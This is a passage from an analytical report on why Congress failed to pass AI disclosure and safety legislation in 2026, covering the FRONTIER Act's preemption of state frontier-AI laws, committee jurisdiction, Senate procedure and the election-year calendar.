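Bullock argued that overriding only the three frontier laws, in exchange for stronger federal versions, would have been a "very reasonable compromise" that could have won over most AI safety groups. But he doubted that courts would read the draft so narrowly. No existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so judges would have no precedents for interpreting it.

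State lawmakers feared the same uncertainty. On June 16, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter warning that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court." One signer was Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who wrote HB 286. The co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue," according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). Two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft.

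### "New substantive obligations"

The FRONTIER Act gave up the freeze on development laws. Section 9 of the text from the U.S. House of Representatives would instead stop states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas:

- what developers disclose about catastrophic risks;
- outside audits and verification of how they manage those risks;
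- the incidents they report to government.

The section preserves general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, state purchasing rules and laws protecting minors. It would never expire, unlike the June draft's freeze.

The bill doesn't define "new," and whether the three state laws survive could depend on that word. If it means obligations that states create after the federal law passes, SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 would all stand, and companies would have to follow them as well as the federal rules. If it means obligations that go beyond the federal ones, states could keep matching duties but not stricter ones. Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives a third reading in its summary, that the clause is "aimed at" all three laws. King, who supports the bill, describes it as preempting "new state laws." A court would start with the bill's text and give little weight to a summary from one sponsor's office.

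If the sponsors' reading of the preemption clause is right, California could no longer use SB 53 to require published frameworks, transparency reports or incident reports. The law's protections for employees who report dangers would probably survive, because the clause covers disclosures "by a developer," not by its staff. California could also argue that the duty to follow a published framework isn't a disclosure duty, but that duty would be hard to enforce if companies no longer had to publish a framework.

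New York's RAISE Act would lose the same core duties. Even if a court read "new" to exclude existing laws, the state's new AI office might be unable to write further rules, since any duty it created after the federal law passed would be new.

SB 315's yearly audit clearly falls within the second area. Its requirement to file a disclosure statement probably does too, because that area covers registration "in connection with" developing a model when the requirement relates to catastrophic risk.

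California's SB 243, as enacted in 2025, requires companies offering companion chatbots to keep sexual content from users they know are minors and to remind those users at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine. The FRONTIER Act would not override these rules. The June draft probably would not have overridden them either, because they apply after deployment, but it might have overridden a law requiring developers to test for such content before release.

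| State law | 2025 House moratorium | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 | Blocked for ten years | Blocked for three years; federal duties replace them | Blocked permanently on the sponsors' reading; may survive if "new" means later laws |
| AB 2013 (training data) | Blocked for ten years | Blocked for three years, with no equivalent federal duty | Mostly survives, because it isn't about catastrophic risk |
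| SB 243 (minors' protections) | Blocked for ten years | Survives | Survives |

The clause reaches further than its sponsors may have intended. Its third area covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model," whether or not the model is a frontier model or the danger is catastrophic. If a state made the developer of a diagnostic program report cancers the program missed, the developer could argue that federal law forbids the state's rule, even though the FRONTIER Act would not require such reports itself. The state could still make hospitals report the errors. A judge might read the area more narrowly because its heading refers to "Frontier AI."

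Americans for Responsible Innovation has warned that drafting problems could extend the clause to state laws protecting patients and consumers. Adding the word "frontier" before "AI model" would fix much of the problem.

In another respect, the clause is narrower than it looks, because all three areas concern information and it doesn't expressly stop a state from regulating safety itself. A legislature could still require a kill switch or a sealed environment for testing a model's hacking abilities. As written, the bill would bar California from asking companies for a safety plan but would still let the state impose one. Companies would argue that such safety rules conflict with the federal scheme as a whole, and a court might agree.

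### Is one national rule worth the cost?

Industry groups argue that different state rules waste money and may contradict each other. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents large technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, so it is of very little use for judging the FRONTIER Act, which would displace only a few of those laws.

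CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gives a better example of conflicting requirements, which is that some states make websites verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can keep to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The three frontier laws don't conflict in this way. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours generally meets all three deadlines, and one framework can satisfy all three states because their requirements are nearly the same. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that the strictest had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had passed. The patchwork could still get worse if 20 more states passed laws, each with its own auditor and reporting portal.

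Bullock's argument, that the federal government would regulate more competently, is stronger. SB 315 gives Illinois no explicit power to write detailed rules for auditors, whom AI companies would choose and pay, so auditors may compete by being lenient. SB 53 lets a company meet its requirements with a vague document, as Bullock says xAI has done. The Commerce Department could set minimum standards for audits and company documents, and it has far more experience running complicated programs. These are reasons to have a federal law, but that law wouldn't have to override stricter state rules. Commerce could write excellent audit rules while Illinois kept its own.

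The case for a federal ceiling on state law is mostly political. Without it, Republicans and many companies have less reason to accept any federal law. States would also be left to manage national security risks they are poorly equipped to handle.

Defenders of state laws can point out that federal proposals borrow from them. Bullock notes that the June draft took some of its transparency rules almost word for word from SB 53, and the FRONTIER Act's compliance audit closely resembles the one in Illinois. If the House's ten-year ban had become law in 2025, California could not have enforced SB 53, and Congress would have had much less to copy. A permanent ceiling would stop states from trying out further improvements.

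A weak federal standard that overrode state law would be hard to correct, because only Congress could raise it, and Congress rarely passes AI bills. Fiefia objected even to a three-year freeze on state AI laws, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI."

Timing makes the problem worse. Under the sponsors' interpretation, if the president signed the FRONTIER Act unchanged on July 1, 2027, California's safety framework requirement would end that day, but the federal one wouldn't begin until July 1, 2028. For that year, no law would require a large developer to publish a safety framework or follow the one it already had. Most companies would probably leave their frameworks online, but they could weaken them without having to explain why.

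State law would stay blocked even if the federal system failed. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online critique of the bill, points out that the bill would displace the three state laws even though the federal version might not survive in court.

### Possible compromises

Narrowing the clause has won the most support so far. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that opposed the June draft, endorsed the FRONTIER Act, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute welcomed the "narrower preemption," though it has complaints about the bill's audits. Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected, mainly because the clause would take effect immediately and never expire.

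Congress could meet both objections and still set a national rule. It could delay each part of the preemption until the matching federal duty took effect, so that SB 53's framework requirement ended the day the federal one began. It could also let state laws revive if a court struck down the federal rules or the Under Secretary failed to issue them. An expiry date on the preemption would press both sides to revisit the subject, though companies would face the old patchwork again after a few years.

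Trahan proposed a bigger change in a revised outline on November 19, 2026. It would replace the FRONTIER Act's clause with "floor preemption," which would override only state laws that are less protective than the federal one. Butler favors a similar approach, in which Congress matches the strongest state protections and courts resolve any direct conflicts.

Under a federal floor, someone has to decide which law is "more protective," and that isn't always obvious. New York can fine a repeat offender up to $3 million per violation, while the FRONTIER Act's limit is $1 million but applies again every day. California's SB 53 requires a framework from any frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, even one that would be exempt from the federal requirement because it has spent less than $1 billion on AI. But the federal law would also cover some companies with too little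 revenue to fall under California's requirement. Comparing whole laws would lead to disputes that are hard to settle, so for a floor to work, the laws would have to be compared one duty at a time.

Congress has handled this before. Under HIPAA, the 1996 health privacy law, stricter state privacy rules survive, and federal regulations define what counts as "more stringent." For financial privacy, Congress gave the decision to a federal agency, now the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. In the AI bill, that job might fall to the Under Secretary, but a political appointee who disliked state regulation could then rule that very little of it was more protective.

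A federal floor, which lets states go further, may also undo the bargain, because Democrats would get both the federal duties and the state laws while Republicans and companies would get only uniform minimums. CCIA was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted praising the original bill, and a floor would give CCIA even less.

As a compromise, Congress could require one set of forms, deadlines and reporting channels nationwide, ensure state officials receive the same reports, and leave states free to require stronger protections. Companies would then file once instead of in several states, which would address their most plausible complaint about duplication. But a state could still order them to make a model safer, and many companies want a national law precisely to prevent that.

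## How do committees and chamber rules hold up an AI bill?

Even if the parties settled their argument over state law, a bill would still have to get through committees and the Senate's rules. Both let a few people, sometimes only one, stop a bill that most members would vote for.

### One bill, eight committees

When a member introduces a bill in the House, the Speaker, advised by the House parliamentarian, sends it to every committee whose subject it touches. One committee takes the lead, and the others consider only the parts in their own fields. The bill normally can't reach the floor until every committee has finished, given up its turn or reached a deadline set by the Speaker.

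The Great American AI Act draft covered research funding, cybersecurity, school curricula, teacher training, workforce programs and frontier models. Filed whole, it would have gone to as many as eight committees, Saxena reported. Other broad AI bills have fared no better:

- The American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act, a Republican bill from September 2025 to override state AI laws, went to twelve committees, including Veterans' Affairs, according to PolicySoup's *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025).
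- The American Leadership in AI Act, which Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced on April 27, 2026, went to seven, including Agriculture and the tax-writing Ways and Means Committee, according to GovInfo's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026).

PYMNTS (2026) described the Lieu–Obernolte bill as something of a placeholder for the next Congress because several committees would each have to vote on their own sections. The bill was still pending in the House Science Committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026).

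Obernolte and Lori Trahan divided their June draft into separate bills so that no committee had to wait for another. But a member who wants more computing power for universities can now vote for that bill alone, and no longer has a reason to accept the frontier rules or the override of state laws in exchange. Obernolte hoped to recombine the bills for a single House vote in December.

### What happened to the eleven bills

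Obernolte said on September 17 that eleven bills carrying most of the package had cleared the Science Committee in July. Committee records show eleven approvals, but only one in July. The House Science Committee approved ten AI bills at a June 25 markup, according to Lofgren (2026), in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup*. On July 21 it took up one more, about international technical standards for AI and other technologies, as listed in the House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup of H.R. 3168, H.R. 8437, and H.R. 9326* (2026). It approved that bill too, according to the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan Legislation*.

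These bills total eleven, so they are probably the ones Obernolte meant. But Saxena reported that the sponsors sent each of the eleven to whichever committee handled its subject, which suggests that some went to other committees. The Education and Workforce Committee marked up its own bill on AI literacy in schools on July 21, according to House Republicans' *Committee Cliff Notes* (2026), although the Science Committee had approved a similar one in June. It is unclear whether the education bill was part of the package.

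Some of the eleven bills were also older than the draft. The House numbers bills in the order members introduce them, and four of the ten from June have lower numbers than the Lieu–Obernolte bill from April. The sponsors had apparently included existing bills in their package as well as writing new ones.

Eight of the ten June bills passed the committee unanimously, and the other two drew one opposing vote each. None would require frontier developers to disclose anything. The READ AI Models Act comes closest, directing NIST to run a pilot program to develop voluntary templates for documenting AI models. Another bill would set up a voluntary system for reporting flaws in AI. Both could make a later disclosure law easier to carry out, since H.R. 8094 also calls for a template.

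Members also kept the votes friendly by putting off disagreements. Obernolte's bill would give CAISI, the government's AI testing center, a permanent legal basis and authorize $20 million a year. He called that insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, said he favored more money but didn't want the figure to endanger the bill. Both men left the question until the bill was nearer a floor vote.

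The chair's power over the agenda also limited what Democrats could propose. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, wanted to offer an amendment directing NIST to study how data centers' use of energy and water affects nearby communities. She said the majority had threatened to pull the bill if she offered it, so she didn't. Babin answered that he encouraged debate but that members should not assume their ideas would automatically be considered. Zoe Lofgren's office complained that Republicans had kept several other Democratic priorities out in the same way.

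None of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by September 17. At least two had been reintroduced after failing in the previous Congress. The CREATE AI Act would make permanent a pilot program that gives researchers computing power and data, and the NSF AI Education Act would expand AI training programs at the National Science Foundation. Axios (2024) reported that the Science Committee approved both in September 2024, along with seven other AI bills, but they expired with that Congress. The committee approved both again in June 2026 with no opposing votes.

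Breadth can't explain that delay. The House has a fast procedure, called suspension of the rules, for bills with wide support. It limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments, and requires a two-thirds vote to pass. A bill that a committee has approved unanimously is a natural candidate, but the majority's leaders decide which bills use the procedure.

### The FRONTIER Act in Energy and Commerce

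The FRONTIER Act, which carries the package's rules for developers, is in a different committee, Energy and Commerce. According to the House's bill history, it was referred there on July 23, with a second referral to Science. The second referral is unlikely to be a serious obstacle, since the Science Committee has been friendly to Obernolte's bills and he chairs one of its subcommittees.

The Energy and Commerce Committee matters more. In late July Obernolte said he "absolutely" thought the bill could get out of that committee in the fall. Its chairman, Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, made no promises, according to Buchanan, and said of AI legislation, "I'm not sure if we'll get there before the election." By mid-September Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November, but none appears to have taken place by early December.

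Obernolte and Trahan both sit on the committee but, as Zweifel-Keegan pointed out, neither holds a leadership post there, so they couldn't schedule a hearing themselves. Under House rules, 218 members can sign a discharge petition to take a bill away from a committee that has held it for 30 legislative days. Only days on which the House meets count, so a bill introduced just before a long recess waits much longer than a month.

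The committee's workload, which also includes health care, energy and telecommunications, may explain some of the delay, but the committee can take up many bills quickly when its leaders want to. On June 24 and 25, two of its subcommittees took up 23 bills between them, on subjects from drug trafficking to electricity prices, according to a list from House Republicans. By then, H.R. 8094, which went to no other committee, had been waiting for three months. Even a narrow bill can evidently stall when the chair isn't ready to move it.

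### The Senate markup that never came

In the Senate, the Commerce Committee is mostly responsible for AI safety because it oversees the Commerce Department, where the government's AI safety researchers work, according to Reuters. In early June, the chairman, Ted Cruz, asked the committee's Republicans for proposals on regulating the industry. He planned to hold a markup on a package of AI bills, possibly including the catastrophic-risk bill that John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating.

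On July 29, Cruz postponed the markup until September because senators had not reached a bipartisan agreement. He also said the committee would spend September on children's online safety, which left little room for AI even if the talks succeeded. The talks did not succeed, and on September 29 he told Everett and Gold that any markup would have to take place in the lame-duck session, after the election. By November he was talking about the next Congress.

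Republicans had a majority on the committee and could have approved a bill without Democratic votes. Cruz waited for an agreement because a party-line bill would almost certainly have failed on the Senate floor, where it would have needed some Democratic votes. Thune, the majority leader, said the negotiators were looking for bills with the "best chance of bipartisan support and passing law."

Waiting also left the public less informed. In a markup, senators must publish a text, offer amendments and vote on them, so the public learns who opposes what. Senators substantially rewrote the 2023 Thune–Klobuchar bill through that process. In 2026 the senators negotiated in private over a draft they never published, and the public learned about their dispute over how much power officials should have mainly from anonymous sources.

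### Sixty votes and a week of floor time

Ending debate in the Senate, a step called cloture, takes 60 votes. Republicans held 53 seats in 2026, so they needed at least seven votes from outside their party. Democrats will have 56 seats in January, according to Lau and colleagues, and will need four Republicans.

Cloture also takes time, even when supporters have the votes. Suppose opponents use every hour the rules allow. On Monday the leader moves to take up the bill and files for cloture on that motion. The Senate votes on cloture on Wednesday, and up to 30 more hours of debate run into Thursday. The Senate then takes up the bill, and the leader files for cloture on the bill itself. If senators go home for the weekend, that vote comes the following Monday, and another 30 hours of debate end on Tuesday. The bill has then taken seven working days, and a contested amendment can add more.

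Spending bills and the president's nominees compete for the same days, so a leader is unlikely to use seven of them on a bill that might fail. Josh Hawley is in the majority party and has a Democratic partner, Richard Blumenthal, on his model-testing bill, but the two still had to write to congressional leaders in September to ask for a vote, Solender reported.

Lack of floor time is a weaker explanation for why the Senate's main AI effort failed. Thune decides what the Senate votes on, and he was one of the three negotiators, so he could have scheduled a week for the bill if they had agreed on a text.

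Congress moved quickly that fall once leaders had an agreement. Two senators from each party wrote the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which speeds up permits for energy projects and data centers, and unveiled it in September after lengthy negotiations. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 on November 20, and the House passed it 249 to 176 on December 1, according to KUNC's *Bipartisan BAAJA energy bill passes; heads to Trump's desk* (2026). Trump signed it two days later, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie Celebrates the Signing of Bipartisan Permitting Reform* (2026).

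The permitting bill was broad, and environmental groups and many tribes opposed it. House leaders sent it to the floor unchanged, and most House Democrats voted no. Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the House Rules Committee, objected that leaders had skipped the usual hearings and markups (Neenan, 2026, *Senate Permitting Package Teed Up for House Floor Vote*). Guthrie, whose committee has held the FRONTIER Act since July, spoke in favor of the permitting bill despite his reservations.

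Leaders can skip committee review for a bill they want. The permitting bill had a finished text that could get 60 votes in the Senate, strong industry support and a president eager to sign it. AI disclosure bills had, at most, some industry support.

### One senator's objection

The Senate can also pass a bill in minutes by unanimous consent. Party leaders' offices usually check with every senator beforehand, and if nobody objects, the bill passes without a recorded vote.

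The Take It Down Act, sponsored by Cruz and Klobuchar, was the only AI law this Congress had enacted by the summer of 2026. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires online platforms to remove them. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in February 2025, and the House passed it 409 to 2 in April. Few lawmakers wanted to defend the conduct it banned, and the bill created no new regulator.

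The 100 senators have far more to object to in a bill that would give officials power over AI models. Cruz stopped Mark Warner's AI Safety Board bill with an objection on September 29, as Rand Paul had stopped John Kennedy's kill-switch bill two weeks earlier. Neither objection led to a vote, so they don't show how many senators would have voted for either bill.

Objecting takes little effort because it requires no supporters. The sponsor can then only change the bill to satisfy the objector or ask the majority leader for floor time. Cruz may also have had an institutional reason to object, since passing Warner's bill this way would have settled a subject his own committee was negotiating.

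Sponsors make such requests even when they expect to lose, because the attempt puts an opponent's reasons on the public record and gives the sponsor something to tell voters about. Warner made his request on the day Trump and the technology executives signed their accord on self-regulation, which made it easy for reporters to contrast the two.

### Riding on a must-pass bill

Sponsors who can't get floor time try to attach their proposals to a bill that is certain to get it, usually the defense authorization act, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. Members who dislike one provision rarely vote against the whole bill, and a president who dislikes one has to veto the entire defense bill to stop it.

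Congress has passed AI policy inside a defense bill before. The bill for 2021 included the National AI Initiative Act, which coordinates federal AI research. Trump vetoed the bill for unrelated reasons, and Congress overrode him on January 1, 2021. A disclosure law that the president opposed would have a better chance inside such a bill than alone.

But this route still involves the committees that normally handle the subject. The leaders of the two Armed Services Committees negotiate the final text, and by custom they ask the leaders of those committees before adding a provision. For the FRONTIER Act, they would ask Guthrie, Cruz and their Democratic counterparts, and an objection from any of them could be enough to keep the bill out.

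The sponsors would also lose control of the text. Negotiators could keep the override of state laws and drop the audits, or the reverse, and publish the result a few days before a vote, with little or no chance for members to amend it. Republican leaders tried to use the defense bill in 2025 to block state AI laws, so the sponsors of disclosure rules can't assume that using it would favor them.

In late 2026, lawmakers in both parties were trying to use the new defense bill to limit chip exports, drawing on four separate bills. Speaker Mike Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported the effort. Chip exports to China fit easily into a defense bill, and the scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had given members a new reason to act. A requirement to publish safety plans is less closely connected to defense, though theft of model weights by a foreign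 government would be a good argument for one.

AI provisions could also go into a budget bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority through a procedure called reconciliation. But provisions in such a bill must have more than an incidental effect on federal spending or revenue, which is why Senate Republicans rewrote their 2025 ban on state AI laws as a condition on broadband money. A rule that makes private companies publish documents has almost no direct effect on the budget and would probably fail this test.

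### Attempts to go around the committees

AI falls under many committees, so lawmakers have tried three times since 2023 to handle it outside them. In 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" where executives and other experts briefed senators. His bipartisan working group recommended in a 2024 report spending at least $32 billion over three years to develop AI and put safeguards around it, according to WFTV.

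In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argue that the secrecy of the Senate's AI forums helped sink the bills that followed. The Senate never released a full record of the forums, so the press and public understood little about the proposals or why they were urgent. Hickok and Rotenberg had asked Schumer in June 2023 to open the meetings, and they say his report included little about guardrails. Schumer has blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations.

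The forums' secrecy was a fault, but it is hard to show that it decided the outcome. The Thune–Klobuchar bill went through the ordinary committee process in the same Congress, with a published text and a public vote, and it died too. A more obvious limitation was that the forums had no power to write or approve a bill, so after the ninth one, senators still had to take their ideas to the committees.

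The House next tried a task force. Its 24 members came from 20 committees and consulted more than 100 experts, according to Ted Lieu's office. Lieu and Obernolte led the task force, which published 66 findings and 89 recommendations in December 2024, according to MeriTalk's *Lieu, Obernolte Roll Out Legislative Package to Shape US AI Policy*. The two took another 16 months to turn some of these into the American Leadership in AI Act, which contains more than 20 bipartisan proposals. The House then sent the bill to seven committees, so the task force had brought committee members together but had not reduced the number of committees that had to agree.

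In February 2025, Obernolte told Axios (*What we're hearing*, 2025) that he wanted a temporary select committee devoted to AI, and that existing committees were resisting because they feared losing jurisdiction. He said he didn't mind if bills still went to two or three other committees, as long as one place in the House was responsible for getting them started.

Senate Democrats took up the idea of a select committee on AI in the fall of 2026. Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked for one on September 9 and Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico on September 24, according to *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026). Luján wrote that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane" and promised that the panel would complement the existing committees. In November, John Hickenlooper of Colorado pressed both candidates for Democratic leader to create a select committee while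 withholding his endorsement.

Committee leaders were unenthusiastic about the plan. Cruz, who will stop chairing the Commerce Committee in January, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense." Ron Wyden, who is about to chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see specifics first, and Bernie Sanders didn't immediately endorse the plan. Lau and colleagues reported that some incoming House committee leaders, seeking to protect their jurisdictions, lobbied against a select panel.

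The chairs have reasons beyond self-interest to oppose a new panel. Their committees already have staff who know the agencies and the law, while a new panel would spend its first months hiring. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* also noted that earlier working groups and new committees had produced little more than basic proposals and road maps.

A select committee's usefulness would depend mostly on whether it could approve bills. Luján's version would hold hearings, coordinate work and make recommendations, and his letter didn't ask for a detailed jurisdiction. A panel that couldn't approve bills would threaten committee chairs less, but its proposals would still have to pass through their committees, as the task force's did.

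A select committee that can't approve bills might still help if the chairs of the standing committees cooperated. The House's select committee on China can't approve bills, but its leaders introduced the bill to force the sale of TikTok in March 2024, and Energy and Commerce approved it two days later by 50 to 0. When the bill slowed in the Senate, House leaders gave TikTok's owner more time to sell and attached the bill to a foreign aid package, which President Biden signed in April.

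In 2002, the House gave a select committee much more power over the bill to create the Department of Homeland Security. About a dozen standing committees had to send recommendations by a deadline, and the nine-member select committee, led by the majority leader, combined them into one bill. The House passed it just over five weeks after creating the select committee. A similar arrangement could have let all eight committees work on the June AI draft at once without splitting it up.

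The Speaker and the president both wanted that bill in 2002, and the chairs gave way. An AI panel with the same powers would need a Speaker willing to impose a deadline on his chairs. Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel. Schumer, whom Senate Democrats reelected as their leader on December 1, had not said whether he supported one.

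## How much of the delay comes from recesses and elections?

House leaders choose which days the House meets and which bills it votes on. The majority leader plans the calendar each year, according to the Congressional Institute's *The Annual Calendar*. In September 2026, Republican leaders canceled two weeks of the House calendar, the same month that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for slower AI development. But extra days help a bill only if its supporters have a text they can pass, so lack of time alone may not explain why Congress passed no AI disclosure bill that year.

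### How many days did Congress have?

Both chambers set their 2026 calendars in November 2025, so sponsors knew that time would be short. The House planned to work until October 1 and return on November 9, according to Roll Call's *House unveils 2026 calendar as election year nears* (2025). The Senate planned to leave after the first week of August and return on September 14, and both chambers would be away for nearly all of October, according to Roll Call's *Senate releases its 2026 calendar* (2025).

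The House then lost some of the days it had planned to use. On June 8 it had about a month of working days left before the election, and canceled votes had already created a backlog, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP faces growing legislative backlog ahead of midterms* (2026). On June 30 leaders sent members home early for the July 4 holiday because a group of Republicans had blocked the annual defense bill, demanding that it include Trump's voter ID bill, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Johnson complained that "we don't have time to waste because we're coming up on an election," according to Salem News' *Republican revolt against Johnson halts business in U.S. House* (2026).

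Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, just as House members were leaving for five weeks.

| Dates | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| July 24 – August 8 | Away | Working |
| August 9–30 | Away | Away |
| August 31 – September 4 | Working | Away |
| September 5–13 | Away | Away |
| September 14–16 | Working | Working |
| September 17 – about October 2 | Away | Working |
| Early October – November 8, including the November 3 election | Away | Away |
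| November 9 | Returns | Returns |
| December 11 | Government funding expires | Government funding expires |
| December 17–18 | Plans to leave on the 17th | Plans to leave on the 18th |
| January 3, 2027 | Congress ends | Congress ends |

Official counts of days in session make Congress look busier than it was because they include "pro forma" sessions, at which a chamber normally does no business. Each chamber holds these sessions during recesses because the Constitution bars either chamber from adjourning for more than three days without the other's consent. The Senate's session on November 5 lasted 29 seconds, according to the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2026).

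The Congressional Record's *Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026) lists 104 days in session for the House from the start of the year through July 31, and the Congressional Record lists 113 through August 31. Members worked normally on only one of the nine August days, and the nine sessions together lasted less than five hours.

Excluding pro forma days, the House worked on eight of the 72 weekdays between the FRONTIER Act's introduction and the election. The Senate had 13 official days in August, but Senate Democrats' *Schedule for Pro Forma Sessions and Monday September 14, 2026* (2026) lists seven of them as pro forma, which leaves six. If senators worked four-day weeks in late July and September, they had about 22 working days in total before the election.

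Even so, both chambers passed many bills in that time. The House passed 14 bills in August, almost certainly all on August 31, its one working day that month. The Senate passed 21 in its six working days. It held only 14 recorded votes in August on all business, including nominations, so at least seven of those bills must have passed without one. An AI bill that nobody opposed could have passed the same way. But the FRONTIER Act had not had a hearing, and members disagreed about some of its main provisions.

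### Why the House went home

On September 1, Johnson told reporters that the House would work "every day that's on the calendar." Two days later, he canceled votes for the last two weeks of the month, according to ABC Audio's *Speaker Johnson, in reversal, cancels House votes* (2026). ABA Banking Journal's *House to wrap up early later this month* (2026) reports that he did so to free members to campaign. The House had planned to sit from September 14 to October 1, up to 12 working days at four days a week, but it sat for three days.

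Congress usually stays in Washington until late September to fund the government before the fiscal year ends on September 30. In 2026 the Senate took up a temporary funding bill in early August, and the House passed it the week members returned, extending funding to December 11. That removed the only deadline before the election. Representative Maria Elvira Salazar, a Florida Republican, said there would be "no consequences" to leaving early (Wu, 2026, *House Republicans may stick around*).

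Leaders may also have wanted to avoid certain votes. In *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*, NPR's McDaniel mentioned Kentucky Republican Thomas Massie's attempt to impeach Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. According to The New Republic's *After 5-Week Vacation, House Suddenly Takes Off the Rest of September*, Massie accused Johnson of trying to block his bill to release more files on Jeffrey Epstein. Massie can't prove the motive, but the House's departure kept both matters off the floor until after the election.

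A vote on AI would have been similarly awkward, because Republicans would have had to choose in public between Johnson's preference for self-regulation and Obernolte's bill. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that leaders had planned to use some of the scarce time before the election for votes that united their party, such as a resolution condemning socialism.

Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards. According to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, they wrote that reasonable people might disagree about the approach, but that "we cannot disagree about the imperative for Congress to act." The House would still have needed a specific bill to vote on, and the most developed one, the FRONTIER Act, had drawn objections from some Democrats because it would override state laws.

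The Senate stayed longer, and its leaders scheduled time in mid-September for a cryptocurrency bill and in the following week for college sports and resolutions to overturn California's vehicle emission standards, according to the Senate's schedule and PSW's *Weekly Round-Up*. Senator John Kennedy thought an AI bill "would be impossible" before the election and probably in the lame-duck session too, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). By September 28, the only AI-related action that looked plausible before the election was a weak measure on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’: Congress struggles with policies rippling from AI development* (2026).

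The Cruz–Klobuchar talks stalled while the Senate was still in session. Cruz attributed this to the lack of a bipartisan agreement, and his explanation deserves some weight because blaming the calendar would have been easier politically.

### Who gained by waiting?

An upcoming election also affects whether a party would rather make a deal now or later. In September, Democrats expected to win at least one chamber, and WVIA reported that they seemed ready to wait.

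Suppose a Democrat values the FRONTIER Act as introduced at 4 out of 10, because it would override some state laws, and a version that keeps stricter state laws at 10. She thinks her party has an 80% chance of winning the House. If rejecting the current bill meant losing it for good, she should wait only if a Democratic House would have a better than even chance of getting the stronger version enacted, since 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 = 4. Expecting those odds would be optimistic, because Trump could veto the bill.

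But Republicans who want to override state laws will probably still want to in 2027, so the first deal might remain available. In that case, the only downside of waiting is some months without a federal law, and waiting is worthwhile for her if the stronger version has even a modest chance. Those months do matter, because a company could have a serious accident that a federal rule would have prevented.

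Republicans had the opposite incentive, because they controlled the House, the Senate and the White House and could expect a worse bargain if they lost any of them. New York's and Illinois's frontier laws were also due to take effect on January 1, 2027, and would be harder to override after that. A Speaker who badly wanted one national rule should have spent September offering safety duties in exchange for it.

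Johnson did not, which suggests that Republican leaders preferred no law to the kind Democrats would accept. Trump's satisfaction with existing powers partly explains this. Republicans also lacked a consensus, according to WVIA, and even a united party would have needed some Democratic senators, who could wait. The election made a deal less attractive to Democrats. It should have made Republicans more eager for one, but there was no sign of that.

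### What the lame-duck session has done

The weeks after an election can help a difficult bill. Members no longer fear voters, some are leaving for good, and the party about to lose power has one last chance to pass its bills. In 2010, Democrats lost the House in November and then, before January, repealed the ban on openly gay people serving in the military. Republicans were in a similar position in November 2026, with a president of their own party ready to sign what they passed. Lee (2026), in a hospital association's newsletter, *On the Hill*, had predicted that if Democrats won either chamber, Republicans would enter the post-election session knowing that their control was ending.

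They used it to pass the permitting bill for energy projects and data centers. On November 9, its first day back, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, according to Crowell & Moring. The bill also directs the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to protect electricity customers from the costs of supplying data centers. The Senate scheduled another vote to limit debate for November 16, according to the Senate Press Photographers' Gallery's *Today's Floor Schedule*, and passed the bill with 62 votes on November 20. Even a bill that started with 73 votes took 11 days in one chamber. The law responds to public anger about AI's use of electricity and does not require developers to disclose anything about their models.

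The other main AI effort concerns chip exports. By December 1, lawmakers were circulating language that would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, which they hoped to add to the defense bill. Nvidia's Jensen Huang testified at two hearings in early December, one of them private. Committees can evidently find time for AI in a lame-duck session when members of both parties are alarmed about the same thing.

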